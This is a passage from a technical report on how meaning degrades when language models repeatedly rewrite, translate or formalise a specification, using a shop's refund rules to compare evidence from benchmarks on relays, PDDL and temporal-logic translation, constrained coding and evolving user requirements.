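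Today's best models would probably score higher. Newer models have since overtaken the top three in the table, including GPT 5.4, which dates from March 2026. Within OpenAI's own series, the score after 20 interactions had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months, and Laban expected models to reach the top of the scale soon if the trend continued. He also noted that the benchmark's documents are small compared with those that companies handle.

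### How losses accumulate

The simplest model of accumulated loss assumes that every round trip keeps the same fraction r of what it receives, which leaves rⁿ after n round trips. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% in the first round trip. At that rate, about 56% (0.943¹⁰) would remain after ten, but 71.5% did. The loss slowed over the relay. Dividing each score by the one before shows that the second round trip kept 94.7% of what it received, the fifth 96.8% and the tenth 99.2%.

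One explanation is that some documents are much easier than others. Suppose a share p of them come through every round trip undamaged, and the rest keep a fraction q each time. The average after n round trips is then

S(n) = p + (1 − p)qⁿ.

With p = 0.66 and q = 0.832, the formula matches GPT 5.4's results in the main relay to within one point at every step. These values were fitted to the published averages; Laban and colleagues did not estimate them. The last row of the table comes from a separate run of 100 interactions.

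| Round trips | GPT 5.4's score | Same fraction kept every time | Mixture of easy and hard documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| 2 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| 4 | 82.0 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
| 6 | 76.4 | 70.3 | 77.3 |
| 8 | 73.1 | 62.5 | 73.8 |
| 10 | 71.5 | 55.6 | 71.4 |
| 50 | 58.7 | 5.3 | 66.0 |

The average loss slows even though no document becomes less prone to losing content. In the first round trip, the hard documents lose about 17% of their content. By the tenth, they have little left to lose, and most of the remaining content is in the easy documents.

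Two groups are too few to explain these results, however. If two thirds of the documents were never damaged, at most a third of the relays could contain a large loss, but 55% did. The average also could not fall below 66, but it was 58.7 after 50 round trips. The "easy" documents must therefore lose something too, and a loss of about a quarter of one percent per round trip would account for the long-run decline. The same arithmetic works within a single document if a few fragile passages are lost early and the rest is hard to damage.

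The timing of the large losses is separate evidence that some documents are more difficult than others. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT 5.4's relays had a large loss. If every relay had faced that risk in every round trip, 78% would have had at least one large loss by the tenth, but only 55% did. Relays that had avoided a large loss so far were less likely to have one next, as would be expected if the difficult documents fail first.

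Repeated edits must explain some of the slowing. Most documents had fewer than ten editing tasks, so later round trips repeated earlier edits, which does little further harm. When GPT 5.4 performed one edit and its inverse ten times, the score fell only from 94.0 to 87.1, while a rotation of different edits on the same documents lowered it to 66.9. But repetition can't explain all of the slowing, because the share kept rose from 94.3% to 96.0% over the first four round trips, before any edit was repeated.

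A test of one round trip is a poor guide to ten because it measures the average loss without showing how that loss is distributed across documents. Suppose two models both score 91 after one round trip. On each trip, the first keeps 91% of every document, while the second keeps 70% of the documents whole and 70% of the content in the rest. After ten round trips, the first scores 39 and the second 71. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 also started close together and diverged, scoring 91.5 and 91.1 after one round trip (two interactions) and 48.3 and 64.1 after ten. If each document keeps a fixed fraction q of its content per round trip, raising the average q to the nth power gives a lower bound on the score after n trips, because the average of qⁿ can't be smaller. All 19 models finished above this bound.

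For a pipeline, it follows that one should test the full number of rewrites, and with different kinds of edit, since a real pipeline seldom performs the same edit ten times. (What a single round trip can prove about equivalence is a separate question, which belongs with back-translation.)

### An earlier experiment with translation

Before DELEGATE-52, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models by having them translate English texts into another language and back, 100 times in a row. The texts were 100 to 200-word passages from news articles, book summaries and film scripts. One article reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from the vehicle and wrote off a £50,000 car. When Llama 3.1 8B translated it to and from Thai, the lorry had become a bus by the tenth round. In the hundredth version, a small car received $50,000 in compensation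 after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

Translating through French, German and Dutch did much less damage than translating through Thai, perhaps because the models had seen less Thai in training. In the hardest version, each round passed through four languages and a random choice of two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found that only 5.4% of the individual statements in the result agreed with the original after ten rounds, and 4% after 100, so almost all the loss came early here as well.

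Mohamed and colleagues found two ways to reduce the damage. The first was to use a low temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. With French and a temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, but at 1.0 it kept falling. The second was to use a restrictive prompt. Of three prompts, the one that told the model not to add, omit or change any detail preserved the most. Both tests used Llama 3.1 8B and 30 news articles.

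Temperature has this effect because a model with almost no randomness gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Once a round returns a text unchanged, every later round will too. Something similar probably happened when GPT 5.4 repeated a single edit. But the stable text still contains the errors from the early rounds, so a plan that passes through three more rewrites unchanged may not match what the shop owner asked for.

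Mohamed and colleagues conclude that distortion is unavoidable. Their own low-temperature result is hard to reconcile with that, and the Python scores in DELEGATE-52 contradict it as a general rule. They tested models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and current models translate far better. The advice on prompts takes almost no effort to follow, but it may not have the same effect on a larger model.

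### What a later stage can recover

A theorem of information theory, the *data processing inequality*, sets a limit on what any chain of rewrites can preserve. Let X be the specification, Y the plan and Z the code. If the coding agent works from the plan alone, so that Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In words, the code can't contain more information about the specification than the plan does.

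Suppose the plan reduces R2 to "a manager approves large refunds". The coding agent may still pick the owner's limit of 500 euros, because 500 is a common round number. But it would also have picked 500 if the owner had said 1,000. The code is right by luck, because the plan no longer includes the limit the owner chose.

The inequality holds even when a stage loses nothing. Splitting a ledger and keeping a record of the order, for example, preserves all the information, so the two sides are equal. The inequality also doesn't measure importance, so a lost "not" may count for less than a lost page of examples. And because it concerns information averaged over everything the owner might have asked for, a single document can still improve along the way. The drops in GPT 5.4's score added up to 32.7 points per relay on average, but the final loss was 28.5, so gains in other round trips offset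 about four points. Perhaps a later session repaired a formatting error that had kept the parser from reading part of a file.

The argument holds only if Z has access to X solely through Y. A model that has memorised the original can draw on it without Y, which is one reason Laban and colleagues avoided famous documents. Letting the stage read the original is more useful. If the coding agent receives R1 to R6 word for word along with its task file, the plan's omissions no longer limit the information available to it, and it can restore the 500 euros from R2 itself. Asking the owner works for the same reason.

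An agent that rereads the original specification can recover lost meaning, but only if it notices that the plan and the original disagree. Rereading also gives the agent more text to process. Additional text made results worse in DELEGATE-52, although that text, unlike a specification, was irrelevant.

The loss also depends on which document each rewrite starts from. If an agent derives each of ten documents from the one before, the losses accumulate, but if it writes all ten directly from the original, each carries the loss of only one rewrite. GPT 5.4 scores about 71 with the first method and about 94 with the second. The second method works only if the original stays current. If the owner later changes the refund period from 14 days to 30, an agent that rereads only the first message will change it back to 14.

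## From prose to planning languages, logic and code

Rewriting a specification as a formal model or as code forces decisions that a rewrite in English can put off. R1 allows refunds up to and including day 30 after delivery. An English rewrite can repeat that phrase without settling whether a "day" is a calendar day or a period of 24 hours, but a program has to use one or the other. If a parcel arrives at 3 p.m. and the customer asks for a refund at 6 p.m. on the 30th calendar day after delivery, the customer gets the refund only if the program counts calendar days.

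The table lists five things that a formal version of R1 and R2 must settle, with the choices used in the examples below.

| | What the prose leaves open | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Does the 500-euro limit apply to each refund or to all refunds on an order? | each refund |
| Units | Are days calendar days or 24-hour periods? Are amounts in euros or cents? | calendar days, whole cents |
| Boundaries | Is the day of delivery day 0 or day 1? | day 0 |
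| Order | Which has to happen by day 30, the request or the payment? | the request |
| Defaults | What if there is no record of an approval? | the refund counts as unapproved |

An agent that translates R1 and R2 without asking the shop owner makes all these choices itself.

### PDDL and temporal logic

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard language for giving problems to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A *domain file* defines the kinds of object, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions, each with preconditions and effects. A *problem file* lists particular objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. Any fact missing from the starting list counts as false. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) defines a valid plan as one in which every action's preconditions are true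 when the action is taken and the goal is met at the end.

Linear temporal logic describes sequences of states, which Abadi and Lamport call behaviours. □x means that x holds in every state from now on, and ◇x means that x holds now or in some later state. x W y means that x holds until y first does, or forever if y never does. The stronger x U y also requires y to hold eventually.

### Encoding R1 and R2

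In PDDL, both requirements become preconditions of the action that pays a refund:

```
(:action pay
  :parameters (?r - refund)
  :precondition (and
    (requested ?r)
    (not (paid ?r))
    (<= (request-day ?r) 30)
    (or (<= (amount-cents ?r) 50000)
        (approved ?r)))
  :effect (paid ?r))
```

The parameter `?r` makes the conditions apply to each refund separately. The third condition, R1, uses the day of the request instead of today's date, so a customer who asks on day 30 can still get the refund even if the manager takes two days to approve it. The last condition, R2, requires that the amount is at most 50,000 cents or that `approved` is already true. A separate action, `approve`, makes `approved` true.

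Any fact missing from the starting list is false by default, so if `approved` is missing, the tool can't pay. If the translator had instead marked each large refund with a fact called `needs-approval`, forgetting to mark one would let the tool pay it without approval.

In temporal logic, take one refund of more than 500 euros, and let a be the manager's approval and p the payment. R2 is then ¬p W a, or "no payment until approval". Someone who thinks of R2 as "first approval, then payment" might write □(a → ◇p), which means that payment eventually follows every approval. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of common formulas, lists the first form as *precedence* and the second as *response*. A companion document, *SPECS Patterns*, describes response as something like the converse of precedence. With an 800-euro refund, the two come apart:

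| What happens | ¬p W a | □(a → ◇p) |
|---|---|---|
| The manager approves, then the tool pays | holds | holds |
| The tool pays and nobody ever approves | broken | holds |
| The manager approves and the tool never pays | holds | broken |

The second formula permits the run that R2 is meant to prevent. A subtler mistake is to write U instead of W, which would require the manager to approve every large refund eventually. Another is to let a and p refer to refunds in general. ¬p W a would then restrict nothing after the first approval, so approving one refund would release all the others.

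A response formula does suit the other half of R1, the customer's entitlement to a refund. For a refund of up to 500 euros, the formula is □((q ∧ d ≤ 30) → ◇p), where q is the customer's request and d is the day it arrives.

R1 is easy to get wrong by a single character. If a plan shortens it to "refunds under 30 days", the precondition becomes `(< (request-day ?r) 30)`, with `<` instead of `<=`, and customers who ask on day 30 don't get a refund.

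### Why the usual checks miss both errors

A syntax check accepts all of these versions, since `<` is as well formed as `<=` and both temporal formulas are grammatical.

Running a planner is a stronger check, but finding a plan can't reveal that a restriction is missing. Suppose the translator leaves the approval condition out of `pay`, and someone asks for a plan that refunds 800 euros requested on day 12. The correct model gives "approve, pay" and the faulty one gives "pay", so the planner succeeds with both. Deleting a precondition can never make a solvable problem unsolvable, because every plan that worked before still works. Running a planner could reveal the error in R1, but only if someone tries a request made on exactly day 30.

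An ordinary test has the same weakness. A test that approves and pays an 800-euro refund on day 12 passes under every version, and so does one that refuses an 800-euro refund on day 45. The tests also need to include a request on day 30, which the tool should accept, and an 800-euro refund without approval, which it should not pay. Even these cases don't help if an agent derives the expected results from the faulty model, because the expected result for day 30 will then be a refusal.

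A planner can also search for a violation directly. If the goal is a state in which the 800-euro refund is paid and unapproved, the correct model has no solution, and any plan the planner finds is a counterexample. This is a job for a planner and not for a language model. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, systems built on four language models recognised unsolvable tasks in under 10% of episodes. (Translating a formula back into English is a further check, with problems of its own.)

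### How well models translate into PDDL

Early in 2025, models were poor at translating English into the planning language PDDL. In *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025) gave twenty models 13,203 English descriptions from the Planetarium benchmark, along with the domain files, and asked for the problem files. Most models usually wrote files that a parser could read, but even the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, produced a file equivalent to the reference only about 32% of the time. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of parseable files and one of the lowest shares of equivalent ones.

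Similar figures still circulate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, puts correctness of meaning on Planetarium at 24.8% to 34.2%. Newer models do far better, as Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. Their system accepts a problem file if it passes five checks:

1. A parser can read it.
2. It uses only declared objects and the facts that the domain file defines.
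3. A planner finds a plan.
4. A separate program confirms that the plan is valid.
5. A language model acting as critic judges the file faithful to the description.

If a check fails, the model gets the diagnosis and up to two chances to repair the file. The researchers compared the files with references only after this step. "Same structure" in the table means that the objects, starting facts, goal and quantity to optimise all match after consistent renaming of the objects. "Same meaning" also accepts different ways of stating the same goal. That comparison needs special software for each domain, which exists for Planetarium but not for the problems in PDDL 2.1, a version of the language with time and numbers. The figures are percentages of about 60 problems per set, after repair and without a worked example in the prompt.

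| Model | Planetarium: accepted | Planetarium: same meaning | Planetarium: same structure | PDDL 2.1: accepted | PDDL 2.1: same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 93.2 | 81.4 | 98.3 | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 100 | 76.7 | 93.3 | 25.0 |

Opus 4.7 got the meaning right in every Planetarium problem, yet almost a quarter of its files had a different structure from the reference. A structural mismatch is therefore weak evidence of lost meaning, and the share of faithful PDDL 2.1 translations could be much higher than the 25% figure. Nobody knows how much higher, which is a problem for R1 and R2 because they need numbers. All five checks can also miss the same error. With GPT-5.5, they passed four Planetarium files out of 59 that had the wrong meaning.

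Some of the PDDL 2.1 mismatches are real losses of meaning. In one, the description required a rover to deliver soil data and "minimize the recharge counter". GPT-4.1-mini set the counter to zero at the start but left out the instruction to minimise it. The planner still found a valid plan, and the critic accepted the file. Rosa and colleagues found that other errors mostly involved missing or incorrect starting facts.

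#### What repair does

Repair helps a file pass the checks more than it helps the file match the reference. On Planetarium, repair raised GPT-4.1-mini's acceptance rate from 33.3% to 50.0% and its rate of correct meaning from 18.3% to 26.7%. On 60 problems from another benchmark, AutoPlanBench, the acceptance rate rose from 40.0% to 41.7%, while the share with the right structure fell from 66.7% to 56.7%. The feedback apparently led the model to change some correct answers to incorrect ones. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had few rejected files to repair.

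The critic is a likely cause. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13, hardly better than chance. It had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. In one rejection, it reported a contradiction because a crate was "clear" while sitting on another crate, although "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate. The critic was GPT-4.1-mini, and the researchers did not audit the stronger models this way.

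Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, measured repair separately from training. They built a benchmark of 13 domains, using fixed templates to generate English descriptions from reference PDDL files. They then compared the facts and plans produced by each model's files with those produced by the references. Before training on examples, Llama 3.1 8B wrote readable files 76.3% of the time, but a planner could solve only 9.7% of those. Training raised the share of readable files that could be solved to 80.1%, and planner feedback added another 0.6 percentage points.

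In their example of a successful repair, the model had left out a road between two places in a delivery problem. The truck couldn't move, so the planner failed, and its diagnosis led to the missing road. This kind of feedback works when an omission blocks the goal. Leaving out the approval condition in R2 would make the goal easier to reach, so there would be no failure to diagnose. Worse, if a problem ought to be unsolvable, a loop that keeps editing until the planner succeeds pushes the model to remove the restriction that makes it unsolvable.

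#### Informal requests, and requests that don't fit

Template-generated English is much tidier than what people type. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of a company that tests video games. More than half came from people who had never written PDDL or seen the domain files. They counted a translation as correct if it matched a reference or a PDDL expert judged it correct. Six models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, scored between 92% and 96%, a good result for informal text. However, the models wrote only the goal, which is usually the shortest part of a problem file.

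Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed with the facts in the domain file, and the models should have refused to write them. Each model still wrote a goal for two to four of these, which was the most common error for most models. An earlier version of the prompt, which did not explain why a goal might be inexpressible, led to many more of these errors. The same error could also turn "settled" in R4 into `paid` if the domain file has a fact for payment but none for settlement.

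All these figures are for problem files or goals, with the domain file given. R1 and R2 are rules about what an action requires, so they belong in the domain file, which Tantakoun and colleagues consider harder to write. The high scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 therefore can't be assumed to apply to requirements like R2.

### Temporal logic is closer to R2, and harder

Studies of temporal logic do test rules of that kind, mostly with older or smaller models. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a specially trained system whose formulas were well-formed 93.7% of the time but equivalent to the reference only 27.8% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with five examples in the prompt, produced equivalent formulas about 15% of the time. The system's automatic checks also ruled out formulas that nothing could satisfy or that everything would. Since 86.2% of its outputs passed all the checks, at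 least 58% of its outputs passed but had the wrong meaning.

Forcing a model to follow the grammar doesn't ensure that its formulas have the right meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), grammar constraints and retrieved examples raised the share of Mistral 7B's formulas that were syntactically valid from 10.0% to 92.8%, and the share with the right meaning from 7.1% to 38.5%. Some of the remaining mismatches came from ambiguous requirements, for which the model's reading may have been as good as the expected one.

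The wording of a requirement affects how likely its meaning is to survive translation into logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that models do well when a requirement has a clear trigger and response or an explicit "until". They do worse with permissions, exclusions and roles, even in short sentences. One requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while others could only listen. Many of the models' formulas for it covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which draws on 112 aerospace requirements, gives an example of a model treating "unless" as a plain "not" instead of "until a condition occurs".

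R2 combines a permission with a role, and many people would write it with "unless", as in "Don't pay more than 500 euros unless a manager approves." The wording "The tool must not pay a refund of more than 500 euros until a manager has approved that refund" is clumsier, but this evidence suggests it is safer to give to a translating agent.

### Adding constraints to code

Code is also a formal language, and models know it far better than PDDL. With code, the question is mainly whether a model can meet many requirements at once, rather than whether it can express one. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) tested this in *Constraint decay* by keeping a program's required behavior the same while adding rules about how to build it. The added rules are what this report calls side constraints, like R3 and R5.

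Every task used the same contract, a machine-readable description of 19 operations for a blogging service, such as creating an article or following a user. For the 80 "greenfield" tasks, an agent started from an empty folder and built the service in one of eight web frameworks. At level L0, the framework was the only constraint. Levels L1, L2 and L3 added one, two or three of the following:

- a four-layer structure in which each layer may depend only on those below it;
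- a particular database, either SQLite or PostgreSQL;
- a particular ORM, which is a library that lets a program handle database records as objects.

The researchers checked behaviour and structure separately. To test behaviour, they sent the finished service 32 requests and made 291 checks on its answers. To test structure, they used simple programs to search the code for the required layers, database and library. A run that broke a structural rule scored zero. The table gives the average percentage of behaviour checks passed for five of the ten main combinations of model and agent software.

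| Model and agent software | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 73.0 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8 | 63.2 | 56.7 | 52.2 |

The eight combinations that scored above 50% at L0 fell by an average of 30 points from L0 to L3. Complete success was much rarer than a high score. MiniMax-M2.5 with OpenHands passed 78.6% of the checks at L3, but only 8.3% of its runs passed all of them and obeyed every structural rule. The first three models in the table attempted only 16 of the 80 tasks, which may partly explain why GPT-5.2's score rises again at L3. Newer models have since surpassed all the models in the table.

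#### Forgotten constraints or harder tasks?

Despite the name "constraint decay", the data suggest that agents mostly keep track of the rules. If agents had forgotten the rules, many runs would have broken them, but scoring the same runs without the structural checks only reduces the average fall from 30 points to 28. Among runs that passed the behaviour tests, at most 0.7% broke a structural rule. A judge model attributed 1% of 194 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next to a constraint violation and about 71% to logic errors, in which the service started but behaved wrongly.

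The size of the fall also depends on which rule is added. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in one constraint. The fall was 19.3 points when PostgreSQL was required, 14.3 for SQLite, 9.1 for the layered structure and 1.5 or less for the ORM. An ORM rule is as easy to forget as a database rule, so difficulty explains the difference better than forgetting does. At L0, an agent can probably keep its data in memory and still pass, whereas a database requires queries, connections and a schema, any of which can go wrong. Faulty queries and database errors caused almost half of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors.

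Agents may have broken more rules than the figures show, because the structural checks would pass code that imports the required ORM and then bypasses it. The contract is also part of the specification. The average run read about three times as much text at L3 as at L0, and an agent busy with a database may have forgotten a detail of the contract. Restating the contract shortly before the agent finishes would help show whether forgotten details or faulty queries caused the failures, since a reminder should fix only forgotten details.

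The 20 feature tasks test whether the problem occurs only when agents build a project from scratch. The researchers removed a feature, such as comments, from working projects that already had layers, a PostgreSQL database and an ORM, and asked agents to put it back. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 50% to 55% of runs, depending on the agent software, and Qwen3-Coder-Next in 13% to 17%. The results show that such work is hard, but they don't show that the constraints are the cause, because these tasks have no unconstrained version for comparison.

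### Writing the specification before the code

Agents sometimes lose requirements during coding even though they have read them. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent must recreate an existing command-line program. The agent has the program's documentation and a copy it can run but not inspect. While recreating a tool called gomplate, GPT-5.5 listed all the tool's groups of functions on its fourth turn. It never mentioned six of those groups again, left them out of its version, and failed 126 tests.

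SpecFirst divides the work between two agents running the same model. The first runs the original program with unusual inputs, deliberate errors and combinations of options, then writes a specification under six headings, including error patterns and edge cases. The second starts with a fresh context and writes the code from that specification, though it can still consult the documentation and the original program. The baseline for comparison was a single agent doing everything.

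| Model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, SpecFirst | Gain in points | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 7.2 | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 3.9 | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | 6.1 | 130% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 2.7 | 51% |

The paper's headline gains of 6.9% to 21.3% are relative to the single agent's score. The absolute gains are between three and seven points, which is modest but consistent across models. The benefit was greatest at high pass rates. GPT-5.5 passed at least 90% of tests on 16.5% of programs, up from 5.5%.

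Part of the gain may come from the extra work rather than the separation. Chen, Chang and colleagues reply that a larger budget would not have helped, because the single agent always stopped by choice, well short of its 1,000-turn limit. But it might have continued if told to investigate further, which they did not test. In the first phase, the specification agents exercised 55% to 58% of the original program's lines, compared with 49% to 55% for the single agents over their whole runs. A fairer comparison would use a single agent told to explore as thoroughly as the specification agents.

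The format of the specification seems to matter less than having one. On 50 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the pass rate was 55.9% without a specification, 60.7% with free-form text, 61.7% with formal "must" and "should" statements plus scenarios, and 62.6% with the six plain headings. Differences of a point or two between formats don't mean much with so few tasks.

Much can also go wrong when the specification is good. The researchers examined 50 failed tests and found that in 52% of them the specification was correct and complete, but the code didn't follow it. In another 40%, the specification was vague, wrong or silent on the point, and the remaining 8% were faults in the test environment. One wrong specification named the wrong output channel for a message, and the coding agent reproduced the mistake. The agent could have run the original program to check. With GPT-5.5, however, coding agents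 that had a specification exercised only 31% of the original's lines, compared with 55% for agents without one. Those with a specification evidently trusted it, which saves effort when it is right but makes them less likely to catch its errors.

SpecFirst also has the advantage of an original program that responds to any query at once and always gives the same output for the same input. For the refund tool, someone has to ask the shop owner, who may not have thought about day 30 before and will probably settle some requirements only after several messages.

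## Working out the current requirements from a conversation

The shop owner settled the refund tool's six requirements in a chat and changed some of them along the way. The chat still contains the old versions, so an agent reading it can follow a requirement the owner has dropped or ignore one the owner still wants. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a test of coding agents in changing projects, covers both errors. After the goal changes, the agent must follow the new goal and keep every requirement still in force.

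### An update rule

Wu and colleagues write the effect of each message as

Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ \ Dₜ) ∪ Aₜ.

Mₜ₋₁ is the set of requirements in force before message t, Dₜ is the set the message withdraws, and Aₜ is the set it adds. To replace a requirement, a message withdraws the old one and adds the new one. Repeating a requirement changes nothing. Suppose R2 started with a limit of 200 euros, and the owner also set a temporary rule, G, against refunds on gift cards.

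| Message | What the owner asks for | Withdrawn | Added | In force afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a manager's approval above 200 euros | none | R2 (200) | R2 (200) |
| 2 | no refunds on gift cards while the accountant is away | none | G | R2 (200), G |
| 3 | an approval limit of 500 euros instead | R2 (200) | R2 (500) | R2 (500), G |
| 4 | an end to the gift card rule | G | none | R2 (500) |

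An agent ends up with three rules if it keeps everything it has read, but with none if it follows only the last message.

An inclusion check won't catch a tool that keeps the 200-euro limit, because the old limit is stricter than the new one. To catch the mistake, a test has to request 300 euros without approval and fail if the tool doesn't pay. Withdrawing a request also doesn't forbid the action, so if the owner said not to bother with the settlement email, a tool that still sent it would break no requirement.

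The rule is trivial to apply once someone has filled in D and A. Filling them in from prose is hard, because "make it 500" may not identify which number the owner means. Repetition can also be ambiguous. Wu and colleagues had to revise four of the test conversations they wrote because repeating one requirement could be read as narrowing the others.

### When the user only adds information

The earliest experiments in this line tested users who revealed their requirements gradually but never changed them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cut 600 complete instructions into fragments and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. Across 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores were 39% lower on average than when the model got the whole instruction at once. When models got all the fragments together as a list, they scored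 95.1% as high as with the original instruction, so cutting up the instructions had itself done little to lower scores. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and then build on it.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times, which let them separate ability from consistency. Scores in a model's best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) grew by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably.

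Newer models cope better. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, also tested conversations in which the user revises details or changes the task, such as going from finding a restaurant to booking it. GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of 200 school mathematics problems from a single message and 97.0% when the user revised two details. Its score fell to 87.5% with two changes of task, and to 80.5% with a mixture of details given late, revisions and changes of task. On 50 software tasks, two revisions did not lower its score.

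Gradual disclosure can even help coding agents. In Feng, Wu and colleagues' *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), 12 models completed 40.3% of 61 tasks when the first message contained all the requirements and 51.6% when the requests arrived one after another. GPT-6 Astra improved from 59.0% to 68.9%. Each request gave the agent another working session, which may account for much of the gain. The simulated user also never withdrew a requirement, so agents could correctly keep adding new requirements to the old ones.

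### Different conversations, same requirements

SpecPath, the test that Wu and colleagues built, does include withdrawals. It has five tasks based on changes to public Python projects. In one, a program must raise an error if a required password or key is missing, but return a default value if an optional one is missing. Each task comes with five conversations that end in the same requirements:

- *Direct*: the user states the final requirements once.
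- *Duplicate*: the user states them, then repeats them.
- *Split*: the user spreads them over several messages.
- *Override*: the user asks for an older version, then replaces it.
- *Cancellation*: the user adds a temporary requirement, then withdraws it.

The agent sees the whole conversation before it starts and always works on a fresh copy of the project, so code from an earlier message can't influence the result. Seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and GPT-5.4-Mini, each ran in two agent programs, and each of the 14 configurations attempted every conversation three times.

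This is a form of *metamorphic testing*, in which testers compare a program's outputs for related inputs instead of checking each output against a known correct answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives the example that paraphrasing a language model's input should not change its output. In SpecPath, the conversations may differ, but the resulting programs must all pass the same tests.

Some metamorphic relations require the output to change. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study that altered what a piece of code did and checked whether a model updated its summary of the code. Agents that track requirements also need such tests, because an agent that ignored the conversation and always used 500 euros would look stable until the owner chose 600.

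Wu and colleagues compared the conversations by grouping their runs into blocks. Each block contains one run of each of the five conversations, with the same configuration and the same task. Of 210 blocks, 127 had a usable result for every conversation, and the agent succeeded on the direct version in 100 of those.

| Conversation | Average success, all usable runs | Failures in the 100 blocks where direct succeeded |
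|---|---|---|
| Direct | 78.8% | 0 (by selection) |
| Duplicate | 75.8% | 19 |
| Split | 77.7% | 11 |
| Override | 81.1% | 8 |
| Cancellation | 80.3% | 13 |

The agent averaged 78.7% on the four indirect conversations, practically the same as on the direct one, but in 35 of the 100 blocks it failed at least one of the four. Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on a clear, consolidated request may still fail when the same requirements are presented differently.

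### How often would a plain rerun fail?

That conclusion is true as stated, but the 35 failures may have little to do with the conversations. Agents don't behave identically each time, and every block gave the agent four more chances to fail. If each further run had an independent 10% chance of failing, the share of blocks with at least one failure would be

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%,

almost exactly the observed figure. What's missing is a baseline: how often an agent that has succeeded on the direct version fails when it gets the direct version again.

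From the published numbers, chance could explain all of the result or very little of it. Direct runs failed in 27 of the 127 complete blocks, or 21%. If every block had the same chance of success, 21% of reruns would fail after an initial success, and if each block's outcome were fixed, none would. The table lists 51 failures in 400 runs, or about 13%, which is between those two rates.

Two details suggest that the cause was chance. The duplicate conversation had the most failures, although repeating a requirement doesn't change which requirements are in force. The averages were also equal, so about as many runs must have succeeded where the direct version failed as failed where it succeeded, which is what random variation would produce.

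Other agents' results vary a lot between identical runs. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, 11.5% of 980 tasks switched between passing and failing across two runs of the same model, even at a temperature of zero. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1 attempted 32 scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

A fair test would run the direct version in blocks of five, select the blocks where the first run succeeded, and count how many contain a failure among the other four runs. If 20% do, the indirect conversations account for about 15 of the 35 points, and if 35% do, they account for none. Wu and colleagues already have three direct runs per task and configuration, so they could make a first estimate without new experiments. Detecting small effects would take many more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results*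 (2026) cites a calculation that it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point difference in success on 500 coding tasks, and about 36 to detect a one-point difference.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They point out that separate runs vary by chance and don't claim that revisions caused the failures. They tested two further direct versions, one reworded and one with neutral messages added, and average success fell by 3.1 and 4.0 points, with margins of error that include zero. But they note that these controls measure averages and can't serve as a baseline for the 35 blocks. Five hand-picked tasks and invented conversations also can't show how common such failures are in ordinary software work. Time limits matter too, since 26 of 32 scored reruns of timed-out runs succeeded with twice the time.

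### Sixty requests for one design

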